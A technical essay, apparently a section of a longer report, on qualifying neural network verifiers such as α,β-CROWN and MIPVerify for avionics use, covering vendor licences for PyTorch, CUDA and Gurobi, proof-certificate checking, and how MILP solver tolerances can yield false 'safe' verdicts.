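PyTorch does best on access. Its source code is public under a permissive BSD-style licence, so an applicant may read it, remove parts and test the rest. It also has a public bug tracker and a large test suite. It lacks the right kind of requirements. The documentation describes what each operation does, but an applicant would need to know how far a computed matrix product can differ from the exact one, for every matrix size and number format the verifier uses. That difference may also depend on the machine. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that PyTorch and TensorFlow behave inconsistently across computing platforms. The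 applicant would have to write an error limit and tests for each operation, describe the path from the Python call to the library beneath it, and review the known bugs. The licence offers no warranty, so nobody is obliged to fix bugs for the applicant.

CUDA is much harder to examine. NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS and the CUDA runtime as compiled code, and its *EULA* (2025) for the CUDA toolkit and display driver forbids users to decompile or reverse engineer them. The *EULA* also has users acknowledge that NVIDIA has not tested or certified the software for use in connection with the design, construction, maintenance or operation of systems whose failure could threaten life, such as avionics. A company that uses a CUDA-based verifier to check a neural network for avionics is using CUDA in connection with the design of avionics, even though the verifier does not run on the aircraft.

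The licence allows such use at the company's own risk. The company must meet the regulations and defend NVIDIA against any resulting claims, while NVIDIA caps its own liability at US$10. NVIDIA chooses whether to issue patches and may change the software without notice. An applicant could test cuBLAS from the outside, but would need a separate agreement with NVIDIA to obtain the requirements, design descriptions and development records.

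Gurobi offers more support. Under its *End-User License Agreement* (2025), commercial customers receive compiled code and a 60-day warranty that it will perform substantially as documented. Customers with a maintenance contract can also report errors, which Gurobi makes reasonable efforts to correct until three years after the major release. If a customer sends in the problem that caused an error, Gurobi may add it to the library of models it uses to test and improve the solver, which gives an applicant a practical way to get neural network problems into the supplier's tests. But Gurobi does not promise error-free operation and prohibits reverse engineering, and its list of support services does not include access to other customers' error reports.

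Some of the terms fit poorly with a frozen, qualified version:

- Gurobi bases upgrades only on its newest release, so an applicant may have to change version, and repeat the qualification, to get a correction.
- Its web licence servers accept only supported versions. An applicant with that type of licence could lose access to a qualified version after three years, although Gurobi undertakes to look for a substitute arrangement.
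- Support does not cover third-party modelling layers, which would include the JuMP interface that MIPVerify uses.
- Commercial customers may not publish "or otherwise make available" comparisons with competing solvers. On a strict reading this covers a comparison given to a certification authority, so an applicant would be wise to get written permission.

Only Gurobi could produce the missing design and test evidence, though it might not have to release its source code. NASA's capsule used a commercial operating system that already had aviation certification, and the contractor let NASA inspect the code and certification records at briefings it controlled. Gurobi could offer something similar, but it would first need records in the form aviation requires, and few of its customers have any reason to pay for them.

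Krodel (2001), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that the more popular ways to compensate for missing records were reverse engineering, protective wrappers, partitioning and service history. These help less with a verifier. The CUDA and Gurobi licences prohibit reverse engineering. Partitioning stops a faulty component from disturbing other software, but not from returning a wrong bound. A wrapper would have to detect wrong answers, which means checking results instead of qualifying the component. Service history requires a stable version, and these products change often.

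### NVIDIA's safety-certified software

NVIDIA has safety-certified software, but it is for vehicles. ISO 26262 grades automotive hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Burke's *Safe Travels* reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD found version 5.2 of NVIDIA's in-vehicle operating system, DRIVE OS, met ASIL B. NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* confirms that this release included CUDA libraries and TensorRT, the company's software for running trained networks. TÜV SÜD later certified DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D, according to an NVIDIA product brief (2025). GPU libraries can therefore pass a demanding assessment.

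The certificate does not cover the libraries on a workstation. On its page for Halos Core, the new name for DriveOS, NVIDIA attributes the ASIL D certification to the "QNX safety configurations" of DriveOS 6.0. QNX is an operating system for embedded computers, and the TensorRT safety package is available only on its safety version. NVIDIA supplies a "proxy" of the safety runtime for other platforms, including its x86 and Linux development kits, and describes those platforms as not safety certified. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN on a Linux workstation uses the ordinary CUDA libraries, which come with the disclaimer about avionics.

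NVIDIA's vehicle software has a similar disclaimer. Unless customers have an explicit warranty that the software complies with automotive safety standards, they acknowledge that NVIDIA has not designed or tested it for systems whose failure could cause injury or death.

Moving a verifier onto the certified platform would be difficult. TensorRT runs fixed networks, whereas α,β-CROWN's search changes from case to case and depends on PyTorch. A developer might be able to compile bound propagation through one network as if it were a network, since it is a fixed series of matrix products. In its release notes for TensorRT 11.0.1 on DriveOS, NVIDIA (2026) warns that the QNX safety package has limited support and may give degraded accuracy. Some models that use sine or cosine may fail because the safe CUDA runtime does not support the code generated for them. An automotive certificate also does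 not imply directed rounding, which a verifier would still need.

The same release notes announce a tool that will run each compiled GPU routine on the target board with boundary test cases, compare the results with an independent CPU calculation and report any difference above a set tolerance. A similar tool for workstation libraries could expose a badly wrong cuBLAS routine, but not an error smaller than the tolerance.

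NVIDIA puts its investment in vehicle safety at more than 15,000 engineering years and 7 million lines of safety-assessed code. These are a vendor's figures for a whole programme, but they may help explain why nobody has made a similar investment in neural network verifiers, which have a far smaller market.

### Cutting down or replacing the components

The simplest way to reduce what must be qualified is to build PyTorch without CUDA, which removes NVIDIA's libraries and driver from the verifier. The standard builds for Intel-compatible processors still use Intel's Math Kernel Library, which is also closed source, so an applicant would do better to choose the open-source OpenBLAS. The applicant would also follow the Alt-Ergo precedent and disable every PyTorch operation the verifier does not need.

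It may be easier to write the necessary operations from scratch. Interval propagation through a fully connected ReLU network needs little more than two matrix products, an addition and a comparison with zero. The main requirement for the upper limits is simply that the program must never return a limit below the exact value of $W^+u+W^-l+b$, where $b$ holds the constants added by the layer. A team could review a program this small line by line and test it on matrices with exactly known products, including sums like $(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000$ that ordinary rounding gets wrong. The team could also write its own GPU routines, as ERAN's developers did, but they would still depend on NVIDIA's compiler and driver.

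Such a program can prove useful properties if it also splits the input region. In the two-input example, interval arithmetic gave $y\le 4$, which was too weak to prove $y\le 2.5$. Suppose the program cuts the range of $x_2$ into pieces $[a,b]$ and leaves $x_1$ in $[-1,1]$. On each piece $h_1\le 1+b$ and $h_2\le 1-a$, so

$$y \le (1+b)+(1-a) = 2+(b-a).$$

Four pieces of width 0.5 therefore prove the property without a MILP solver. However, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Four pieces per input would mean $4^5=1024$ cases for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and about $10^{472}$ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Real networks may also need much narrower pieces. Splitting the inputs can therefore realistically replace the solver for some small controllers, but not for image classifiers.

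The obvious substitute for a commercial MILP solver is an open-source one such as HiGHS or GLPK, which an applicant could inspect, cut down and modify. That removes the licence obstacles, but the applicant would still have to qualify the solver, since both are floating-point solvers written for general use. An exact solver would avoid rounding errors but would be even slower.

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran several types of verifier on one small but difficult network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 500 ReLU neurons and was not trained to be easy to verify. Attacks showed that at most 90% of the images could be robust.

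| Verifier | Main component for the proof | Time limit per image | Images verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | PyTorch | 10 s | 33% | 6.9 s |
| α,β-CROWN | PyTorch | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
| Full MILP encoding | MILP solver | 10,000 s | 40% | 6,100 s |
| nnenum | GLPK | 10,000 s | 49% | 4,995 s |
| Marabou 2.0 | Its own simplex engine | 10,000 s | 28% | 6,200 s |

nnenum, which uses no commercial software, proved the most, so replacing a component does not necessarily mean proving less. But it took an average of 83 minutes per image, whereas α,β-CROWN verified a third of the images with a ten-second limit. The time limits differ, so the comparison is rough. Liao and colleagues saw no point in trying nnenum, Marabou or the full MILP encoding on larger networks.

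Liao and colleagues' method runs α,β-CROWN briefly and then solves many small MILPs, each of which describes only a few neurons exactly. On the hard networks, including one with more than 2 million parameters, it left 8–15% of images undecided, compared with 20–58% for α,β-CROWN alone. The best results on these networks thus came from combining PyTorch with a MILP solver, so a project that wanted the same results would need evidence for both. Liao and colleagues could not test GCP-CROWN, a slightly more accurate relative of α,β-CROWN, because they had no licence for CPLEX.

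### Verifying the network's C code

A more radical alternative is to avoid neural network verifiers altogether. A developer can translate the network into plain C, add the property as an assertion and give the program to a software verifier, which tries to prove that the assertion can never fail. A proof obtained this way does not depend on PyTorch, CUDA or Gurobi. It also applies to the network as executed if the deployed program uses the same C code and the compiler preserves its arithmetic.

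Floating-point arithmetic can differ from the real-number model in ways that matter. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at an input roughly 0.000003 higher. A proof about real numbers would miss this drop, but a bit-precise software verifier should find it.

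To measure how well such tools work, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single functions to whole networks. They know the right answer for each, in many cases by construction or by trying every possible 32-bit input. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

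Many of the errors involved the C mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the exponential and hyperbolic tangent. The C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation, so a verifier has to model what they return. CBMC, for instance, often lets such a function return any number, which produces counterexamples that could never occur. Manino and colleagues therefore repeated the runs with the functions' source code from MUSL, an open-source C library.

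| Software verifier | Correct | False safe | False alarms | Correct with MUSL | False safe with MUSL | False alarms with MUSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 354 | 0 | 25 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 147 | 0 | 3 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 123 | 0 | 5 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 46 | 27 | 18 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 17 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
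| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MUSL code eliminated most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka, but it raised PeSCo's false safe verdicts from 10 to 27. The original 10 were all on ReLU networks, which don't need the mathematical functions, so a better library model could not have prevented them.

Scale is as serious a problem as accuracy. The benchmark includes 331 programs based on VNN-COMP networks that Manino and colleagues describe as relatively small for that competition. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven verifiers solved none. ESBMC did best among the tools that made no errors in the original runs, but in one synthetic category, Lipschitz-bounded networks, most of those it solved had layers only four neurons wide.

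ESBMC's history also shows why evidence has to be renewed for each version. Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, ran its competition versions from 2018 to 2026 on the benchmark. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers, 210 of them false safe verdicts. They traced the surge to a faulty implementation of one proof method, which nobody had noticed until they released the first NeuroCodeBench. The 2024 version made no errors, and the 2025 version gave 10 false safe verdicts. The 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 programs, down from 231 the year before.

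Software verifiers also rely on external components. ESBMC, like Kind 2, uses an SMT solver, so a project that replaced Gurobi with ESBMC could end up relying on one of the large solvers that Tinelli considered infeasible to qualify.

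## The view that components stay untrusted and each result is checked

Tinelli proposed another way to handle solvers that are too large to qualify, which is to leave them untrusted and check every answer. The solver writes a certificate along with its answer, and a much smaller program, the checker, examines the certificate. Finding a proof can take hours of search by heavily optimized code, whereas checking one mostly means confirming that each step follows a fixed set of rules. If every step does, the property holds even if the solver has bugs.

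With certificates, a project that uses α,β-CROWN or MIPVerify would have evidence about each verdict, instead of the evidence about a tool version that qualification provides. It would not need cuBLAS's design records or Gurobi's source code. Earlier proofs would remain valid after a new driver or solver release, and the checker would examine later ones in the same way. Gaps in the solver's test coverage would also matter less, because the checker examines the output of the run that produced the proof.

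Only "safe" verdicts need this treatment, since running the network is enough to check a counterexample.

### What a user still has to trust

Tinelli's nine conditions for trusting a model checker shrink to five once a separate program checks its certificates. Set side by side, the two lists show where the burden goes:

| Condition | Model checker alone | With a certificate checker |
|---|---|---|
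| The logic is sound | Required | Required |
| The model and property describe the real system | Required | Required |
| The tool translates its input correctly | Required | The certificate must cover this |
| The algorithms are sound | Required | Not required |
| The code implements them correctly | Required | Not required |
| External libraries and tools are correct | Required | Not required |
| The compiler translates the code correctly | Required | Required for the checker only |
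| The machine runs it correctly | Required | Required for the checker only |
| The program reads input and reports output correctly | Required | Required for the checker only |

The checker's own rules and code must also be correct. For a neural network verifier, the sixth row covers PyTorch, CUDA and Gurobi, so the components that cause the most trouble in qualification no longer have to be trusted. The second row still applies. If an engineer writes the wrong threshold into a collision-avoidance property, even a correct certificate will prove the wrong property.

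### How Kind 2 produces checkable proofs

When Kind 2 proves that a property holds at every step of a control program, it writes a certificate consisting of a number $k$ and a formula, usually the property plus extra facts about the program. The certificate is valid if the formula holds for the first $k$ steps, holds at the next step whenever it has held for $k$ steps in a row, and implies the property.

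Kind 2 passes these claims to CVC4, which proves each one and writes the proof in the LFSC format. The LFSC checker then checks the proof rule by rule. CVC4 is itself one of the large solvers, but it doesn't have to be trusted because the checker examines its work. Tinelli put the checker at 3,500 lines of C++. Mebsout and Tinelli reported in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems* that it had grown to 5,300 lines by 2016, plus 444 lines of proof rules.

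The certificate concerns Kind 2's internal version of the program, so a translation error could still invalidate the result. Kind 2 therefore also obtains a translation from JKind, a similar tool that a different team wrote in a different programming language. It then proves that the two versions, given the same inputs, always agree on whether the property holds, and produces a certificate for that proof. The comparison will miss an error if both tools mistranslate the program in the same way, and Mebsout and Tinelli list the absence of such shared errors among the things a user still has to trust.

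In tests on programs whose properties Kind 2 could prove within five minutes, the method produced and checked a proof of the property for about 80% of the programs and a complete proof, including the translation, for 60%. Most failures came from gaps in CVC4's ability to produce proofs.

Some of the successes also had gaps, because CVC4 could insert a special rule that accepts any formula where it could not justify a step. Mebsout and Tinelli described this as temporary, but according to Kind 2's current manual page, *Proof Certificates*, proofs from CVC4's successor, cvc5, still contain such gaps by default. An option makes the gaps smaller but the proofs orders of magnitude larger. A result may therefore still depend partly on trusting the solver, even when the checker reports a valid proof.

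Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, chose a stricter rule for certificates from the SMT solver z3, under which a hole always fails the check. This is the right rule for a safety case. It rejects some correct proofs, but an accepted proof no longer depends on the solver.

### How long checking takes

Tinelli's talk included preliminary times for thirteen programs. On the ten small ones, checking the certificate took less time than the original proof. On the three large ones it took about two and a half to three times as long. The table gives times in seconds for two of the slower small programs and all three large ones:

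| Program | Proving the property | Writing the certificate | Checking it | Solver used for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle_peg_impossible | 7.47 | 20.17 | 5.70 | CVC4 |
| pid | 8.73 | 4.69 | 3.64 | CVC4 |
| WBS | 806 | 866 | 2,036 | Z3 |
| Leader_Selection | 1,247 | 1,026 | 4,049 | Z3 |
| Pilot_Flying | 3,342 | 5,581 | 10,628 | Z3 |

For Pilot_Flying, writing and checking the certificate took almost five times as long as the proof. These figures include the time an SMT solver took to confirm the three claims, but omit the last stage, in which the LFSC checker examines the solver's proofs. Mebsout and Tinelli later found that the time for the whole chain, including that stage and the translation check, was within one order of magnitude of the time for the original proof.

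More recent results are better. Philipp certified all 3,726 z3 queries that arose when Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, checked 20 programs. Verus took 1,405 seconds and the checking took 1,345. The ratio varied from about 0.6 for one large program to 7 for another, so a project would have to measure it on its own problems before planning around an average.

The organizers of a 2024 hardware verification competition made certificates compulsory. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*, report that checking every result of the winning tool, ric3, added 34% to its running time. Their checker calls a SAT solver, a program for purely true-or-false constraints, and accepts its answers without checking them. Checking the SAT solver's proofs as well would take more time.

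A few hours of checking adds little time to a certification project that lasts years. The delay matters more during development, when engineers may retrain a network and repeat the proofs every week, but they could skip the checker until the network is final.

### An isolated neural network verifier

A developer could apply the same idea by splitting a neural network verifier into two programs. The untrusted program would contain the search and everything it uses, including PyTorch, CUDA, the solver and the ONNX converter. It would run in its own process and write a certificate. The second program, the checker, would read the certificate along with the original network and property, and only it could report "safe". *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a pipeline of this kind, with a checker that uses exact arithmetic.

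For the two-input network with the property $y\le 2.5$, the certificate would list the three cases that remained after splitting, with the numbers that justify the bound in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each bound is below 2.5. If the search had skipped the case in which both neurons are active, the checker would find the gap. If a GPU error had reduced the upper limit of $z_1$ from 2 to 1.9, the checker would find no valid justification for 1.9 and reject the certificate.

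Separate processes are worth the trouble because a faulty library can overwrite memory elsewhere in its own process or change the rounding settings that other code relies on. If the checker receives only a data file, the library can affect it only by supplying bad data.

The checker has to read the original network and property itself, since a proof can be valid for the wrong problem. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new SMT solver that ignores commands to withdraw assumptions. Given a script that assumes $x=1$, withdraws that assumption and then assumes $x=2$, Sundance answered "unsat" and supplied a valid proof that $x$ cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's SAT proof checker accepted the proof because it was correct for the problem that Sundance had passed on. A faulty ONNX converter could cause the same kind of error in a neural network verifier.

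The two programs should also share no numerical library. If both used the same matrix routine, a single fault in it could make one program produce a wrong bound and the other confirm it. DO-330's note on shared libraries describes this danger.

Finally, the checker should treat a missing, incomplete or malformed certificate as no result. Philipp's checkers follow this rule. A "not certified" result doesn't show whether the property holds, and a damaged line can only make a step fail. Under these rules, a driver crash or a wrong product from cuBLAS could prevent the project from obtaining a proof, but could not by itself cause a false "safe" verdict.

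A user of such a verifier would still have to trust:

- the property, as a statement of what the aircraft needs
- the checker's reading of the network and property files
- the rules for accepting a certificate, and the code that applies them
- the checker's compiler and standard library, the operating system, the processor and the memory
- the code that prints the verdict
- the match between the network that the checker read and the one on the aircraft, including any difference between real-number and floating-point arithmetic

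Philipp found a weakness even in the simple code that prints the verdict. In an early version of one checker, swapping two exit calls made the program print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and the altered program still passed formal verification. Philipp then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict.

Running a second checker, built with a different compiler, on a different machine would reduce the risk from the compiler and processor. This is cheap because a checker needs neither a GPU nor a solver licence.

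### Changing the verifier

This approach requires changing the verifier to record a reason for each step. Participants in the hardware model-checking competition told the organizers that generating certificates took substantially less effort than writing correct model-checking algorithms. The competition required certificates, and nine tools entered, up from three in the previous edition. The requirement did not favour slow tools, since ric3 beat the 2020 winner, abc, even when ric3's time included checking.

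The work also improved the tools. Froleyks and colleagues report that every entrant produced invalid certificates at first, but that most could handle thousands of randomly generated tests after the organizers sent developers small failing examples. In the competition, 44 of 1,536 certificates were still invalid, including eight supposed counterexamples for designs that other tools had proved safe.

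All of this depends on access to the source code. abc had dominated the competition since 2008 but could not enter because it does not produce certificates. Philipp could modify z3 and the open-source solver clingo, where writing proofs increased solving time by about 16%. Gurobi's customers cannot make such changes, so a MIPVerify user would need either Gurobi's cooperation or a way to build certificates from what the solver already returns. α,β-CROWN's source is public, but its developers would have to decide what to record from a search that bounds many cases at once on a GPU.

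### The size of certificates

A verifier may split a problem into millions of cases, and the proof has to account for all of them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) write that proofs from neural network verifiers are so large that they strain the verifier's memory and slow the checker. They also report only a handful of attempts to produce such proofs.

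Much of a proof's bulk is unnecessary because the verifier records many intermediate facts during the search that the final proof never uses. Isac and colleagues trace which facts each conclusion depends on and delete the rest. Depending on the benchmark, their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verifier's running time. Kind 2 does something similar, and in one case removed 236 of the 243 facts in a certificate.

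The hardware certificates were small, averaging 1.74 times the size of the design. Even the largest, with over 7 million gates for a design of fewer than 2,000, took less time to check than to produce. These results are encouraging, but a hardware certificate can often summarize a whole search in one formula, whereas a branch-and-bound proof normally has to list its cases. The results from Isac and colleagues are therefore a better guide for neural network verifiers.

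A proof can still grow exponentially on a hard problem after unused facts are deleted. But the verifier works through every case to find the proof, so any problem it can finish has a certificate with a manageable number of cases. Speed is a more serious concern for α,β-CROWN, because a GPU can bound cases far faster than a careful checker on a CPU can examine them.

### Qualifying the checker

The checker must be qualified because the project relies on its results, but this is much less work than qualifying a solver. The LFSC checker is about half the length of Alt-Ergo, which took two to three person-months to qualify, and the major SMT solvers are roughly 20 to 50 times as long as the checker. The checker also needs to change only when the certificate format does. Mebsout and Tinelli prefer this approach to proving the model checker itself correct, which would take an enormous effort and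 require new proofs after every modification.

A small program can still be wrong. Philipp found that three SAT proof checkers, which people had relied on because checking is supposed to be simple, accepted proofs of false claims. Two of the mistakes were simple. One checker accepted a final step that had no justification, and another, the widely used drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because it took the leading zero to mean base eight.

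Philipp's remedy was to have the checkers proved correct and, for most certificate formats, to have two built separately. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, including 87,245 lines of Rust. A person reviewed only the specifications, about 5,100 lines in two matching versions. A regulator might well want someone to read more, especially the file readers, which in several cases were trusted without a full proof. But the specification of what a correct checker must do can be very short; for SAT proofs, the main version is 26 lines.

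Qualifying the checker is safer than trying to avoid qualification by running two unqualified tools and comparing their answers. Pothon notes that DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative method of qualification but does not define how much credit an applicant receives for using them, so authorities may differ on this. At TQL-5, qualifying the checker would consist mainly of tests, including many with deliberately false certificates. The full description required at TQL-4 is realistic for a program of a few thousand lines. It would cover the part of the tool chain that determines the verdict, which a description of MIPVerify would not.

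## How a MILP solver can wrongly report that a network is safe

The benefit of checking every result depends on how often unchecked results are wrong, and on whether the errors make networks look safe or unsafe. This section starts with Gurobi because its documentation describes many of the ways its answers differ from exact mathematics.

A verifier can use a MILP solver in two ways. It can add the violation of the property as a constraint, so that "infeasible" means there is no counterexample, or it can minimize an output and compare the minimum with the threshold. In both cases, an error that admits points the network can't produce can cause a false alarm, while an error that removes a real counterexample or makes the minimum too high can cause a false safe verdict.

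### Gurobi's tolerances

Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Allowed range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeasibilityTol | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-2}$ | How far a solution may violate a constraint |
| IntFeasTol | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-1}$ | How far an integer variable may be from a whole number |
| MIPGap | $10^{-4}$ | 0 upwards | The relative gap between the best solution and the proven bound at which the search stops |
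| MIPGapAbs | $10^{-10}$ | 0 upwards | The same gap in absolute terms |

The first two tolerances are absolute, so their effect depends on the units of the model. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains that for a constraint with values around 1,000, a violation of $10^{-6}$ is one part in a billion. For a variable that ranges only from $-10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$, the same violation is half the range.

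Tolerances create what Gurobi calls a "gray zone" of points that slightly violate the constraints. The solver may accept such a point if it comes across one, but doesn't search for them, so the same model can come back as feasible or infeasible. Gurobi's example is

$$x + 10^8 y = -1, \qquad x \ge 0, \quad y \ge 0.$$

This has no exact solution, since the left side can't be negative. If the algorithm sets $y$ to zero, it gets $x=-1$, a clear violation, and reports "infeasible". If it sets $x$ to zero, it gets $y=-10^{-8}$, which is within tolerance, and reports "feasible". For a verifier this inconsistency is fairly harmless, because "infeasible" is correct and "feasible" is a false alarm.

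Gurobi is thus designed to return solutions that satisfy the constraints to within the tolerances. It doesn't guarantee that an "infeasible" result is mathematically proven. It can supply the data for a proof of infeasibility on request, but only for linear programs, not for the mixed-integer problems that MIPVerify creates.

### An inactive neuron that outputs 1

Suppose a verifier knows only that a neuron's input $z$ lies between −100,000 and 100,000. The usual ReLU encoding is then

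$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 100{,}000\,a, \qquad h \le z + 100{,}000(1-a),$$

where $a$ should be 0 or 1. If $z=-3$, the neuron is inactive and its output $h$ should be 0. With exact integers, the constraints guarantee this.

But Gurobi treats $a=0.00001$ as 0. The third constraint then allows $h$ to reach 1, and the fourth allows anything up to 99,996, so the solver can return $h=1$ for a neuron that is switched off. If the property requires $h$ to stay below 0.5, the verifier reports a violation. An engineer who runs the network on that input gets 0 and sees that the violation was a false alarm.

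Gurobi's documentation describes the same effect in planning models. A constraint $x\le 10^6y$ should keep $x$ at zero when the binary variable $y$ is zero, but the default tolerance lets $x$ reach 9.999.

The possible error is roughly the limit on the neuron multiplied by the integrality tolerance. If bound propagation had shown that $z$ lies between −2 and 2, the inactive neuron could output at most 0.00002. Tighter limits are the best way to reduce this error, and verifiers already look for them because they speed up the search. They don't remove the error completely, since later layers can add up many small errors and multiply them by large weights. Gurobi also has an IntegralityFocus setting, which makes the solver look for solutions that stay nearly feasible when the integer variables are rounded to whole numbers, though according to the documentation it won't always find them.

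Lowering the integrality tolerance to $10^{-9}$ instead would limit the inactive neuron to an output of 0.0001, but it can cause a worse error. AIMMS, a modelling system that can use Gurobi, warns in *Integrality* that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if this tolerance is too small. AIMMS gives the same warning about the constraint tolerance in *Feasibility*.

Rounding errors can cause a solver to wrongly report that a network is safe. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 100,000 are about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ apart, so a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ spans fewer than 70 such steps. In a calculation with thousands of terms, rounding errors could add up to more than that. A real counterexample would then appear to violate a constraint, and the solver could reject it. Tightening the tolerances to get rid of false alarms may therefore make false safe verdicts more likely.

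When a counterexample fails the verifier's check, the verifier should report "unknown", because the solver may have stopped at that spurious point before reaching a real counterexample. If the verifier discards the point and prints "safe" instead, an otherwise harmless error can lead it to declare an unsafe network safe.

### A minimum that the solver hasn't proved

Suppose an output $y$ must exceed 1000 everywhere in the input region, and the verifier uses Gurobi to minimize $y$. During the search, Gurobi keeps two numbers, which Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* calls ObjVal and ObjBound. ObjVal is the value of the best solution found so far. ObjBound is the proven lower bound, so no solution should have a value below it. The true minimum lies between the two.

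If ObjVal is 1000.05 and ObjBound is 999.95, the relative gap is

$$\frac{|999.95-1000.05|}{|1000.05|} \approx 0.000099995.$$

The relative gap between ObjVal (1000.05) and ObjBound (999.95) is just under the default limit of 0.0001, so Gurobi stops and reports an optimal result. The true minimum could still be 999.97, which is below the threshold of 1000 and would violate the property. In that case, a verifier that compares ObjVal with the threshold wrongly declares the network safe. A verifier that compares ObjBound with the threshold leaves the property undecided.

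Gurobi has behaved as documented. The mistake is in the verifier, perhaps in a single line of code, and tests on properties that hold by a wide margin won't reveal it. Anyone qualifying a MILP-based verifier should therefore check which number it reads from the solver.

The risk depends on how the verifier writes the property. Gurobi divides the gap between ObjVal and ObjBound by ObjVal, so the absolute gap it allows grows with the size of the output. For the ACAS Xu property with a threshold of 1500, that gap is about 0.15. A robustness property, by contrast, usually requires the difference between two scores to be positive. If ObjVal is positive and the relative gap is below 0.0001, ObjBound must be at least 99.99% of ObjVal and therefore also positive, so a verifier that reads ObjVal instead of ObjBound still gets the right answer.

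Minimizing $y-1000$ instead of $y$ protects the first property in the same way. The two numbers become 0.05 and −0.05, so the relative gap is 2 and the search continues. The verifier could also set MIPGap to zero, or avoid the gap by asking whether any input gives $y\le 1000$.

Even ObjBound is a floating-point result. A bound of 1000.0000001 is weak evidence that the true minimum exceeds 1000, so it would be safer for a verifier to require some margin. The margin would protect against ordinary rounding errors, but not against a serious bug in the search.

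### Presolve and badly scaled problems

Before the main search, a MILP solver runs presolve, which makes the model smaller by tightening limits, fixing variables and removing constraints that look redundant. *Presolve*, a page from an older Gurobi manual, says this can contribute to numerical issues. It recommends comparing the range of coefficients before and after presolve. If the range has become much worse, the user can switch off aggregation, one type of simplification, and then all of presolve if necessary.

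A solver may also find a borderline model infeasible with presolve but feasible without it. Gurobi explains that this can happen when presolve fixes a variable at one of its limits, because the variable then has no tolerance to absorb part of a slight violation.

This matters to a verifier because many of the numbers it gives the solver are already rounded. Rounding may have moved a limit inwards, so that a genuine counterexample violates it by $10^{-13}$. The solver's tolerance would normally allow this violation, but if presolve fixes the variables involved, it may remove the counterexample.

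A larger range of coefficients makes these problems more likely. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear program of 975 constraints and 2,172 variables, whose optimum is about −4497.28. A script multiplies or divides the columns by random factors. This is equivalent to changing the variables' units, so it can't change the optimum in exact arithmetic.

| Largest rescaling factor | Simplex iterations | Result |
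|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | Correct optimum |
| $10^3$ | 1,476 | Correct optimum |
| $10^7$ | 16,200 | Correct optimum, with a warning of a large constraint violation |
| $10^8$ | 488 | "Infeasible or unbounded model" |

The last run took 0.01 seconds and gave the wrong answer. Gurobi attributes the error to fixed tolerances and the changed geometry of the problem rather than to a bug, but this distinction hardly matters for a safety case.

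A verifier should report "unknown" when the solver returns the status "infeasible or unbounded", because the problem may be neither, as in Gurobi's example. A developer might reasonably treat this status as "infeasible" and report that the property holds, since the problem can't be unbounded if every input and neuron has a finite limit. Gurobi suggests turning off a group of simplifications called dual reductions to get a more definite status.

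Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude where possible, and treats any constraint coefficient smaller than $10^{-13}$ as zero. Loose limits on neuron values make this range hard to keep. A network with weights of 0.001 and neuron limits of 100,000 already spans eight orders of magnitude. Gurobi logs a warning when the range is large, but the warning is only a rough guide, because it appeared in all four runs, including the unscaled one.

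### False safe verdicts on networks with extreme weights

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of the problem in a neural network verifier. It tests MIPVerify on small networks with one input between 0 and 1. Each network had a known counterexample, so the correct answer was "feasible".

The experiment used 500 random values for a parameter that controlled how steeply part of the network changed. It combined each with 17 values of a large weight, from $2^{54}$ to $2^{70}$, or roughly $10^{16}$ to $10^{21}$. MIPVerify wrongly found the problem infeasible for all 8,500 combinations with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK alike, although the three solvers' agreement doesn't make them independent checks. The error occurred because the 1 that created the counterexample was lost to rounding when summed with such a large number.

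Solver errors can also enter while MIPVerify prepares each problem. Zombori and colleagues describe how it bounds the input of each ReLU, first with interval arithmetic, then with linear programs, and finally with MILPs that it stops early. If the bounds show that a neuron's input is never positive, MIPVerify replaces the neuron's output with zero. A wrong bound can therefore remove a neuron that matters before the main search begins, and that search would not restore it.

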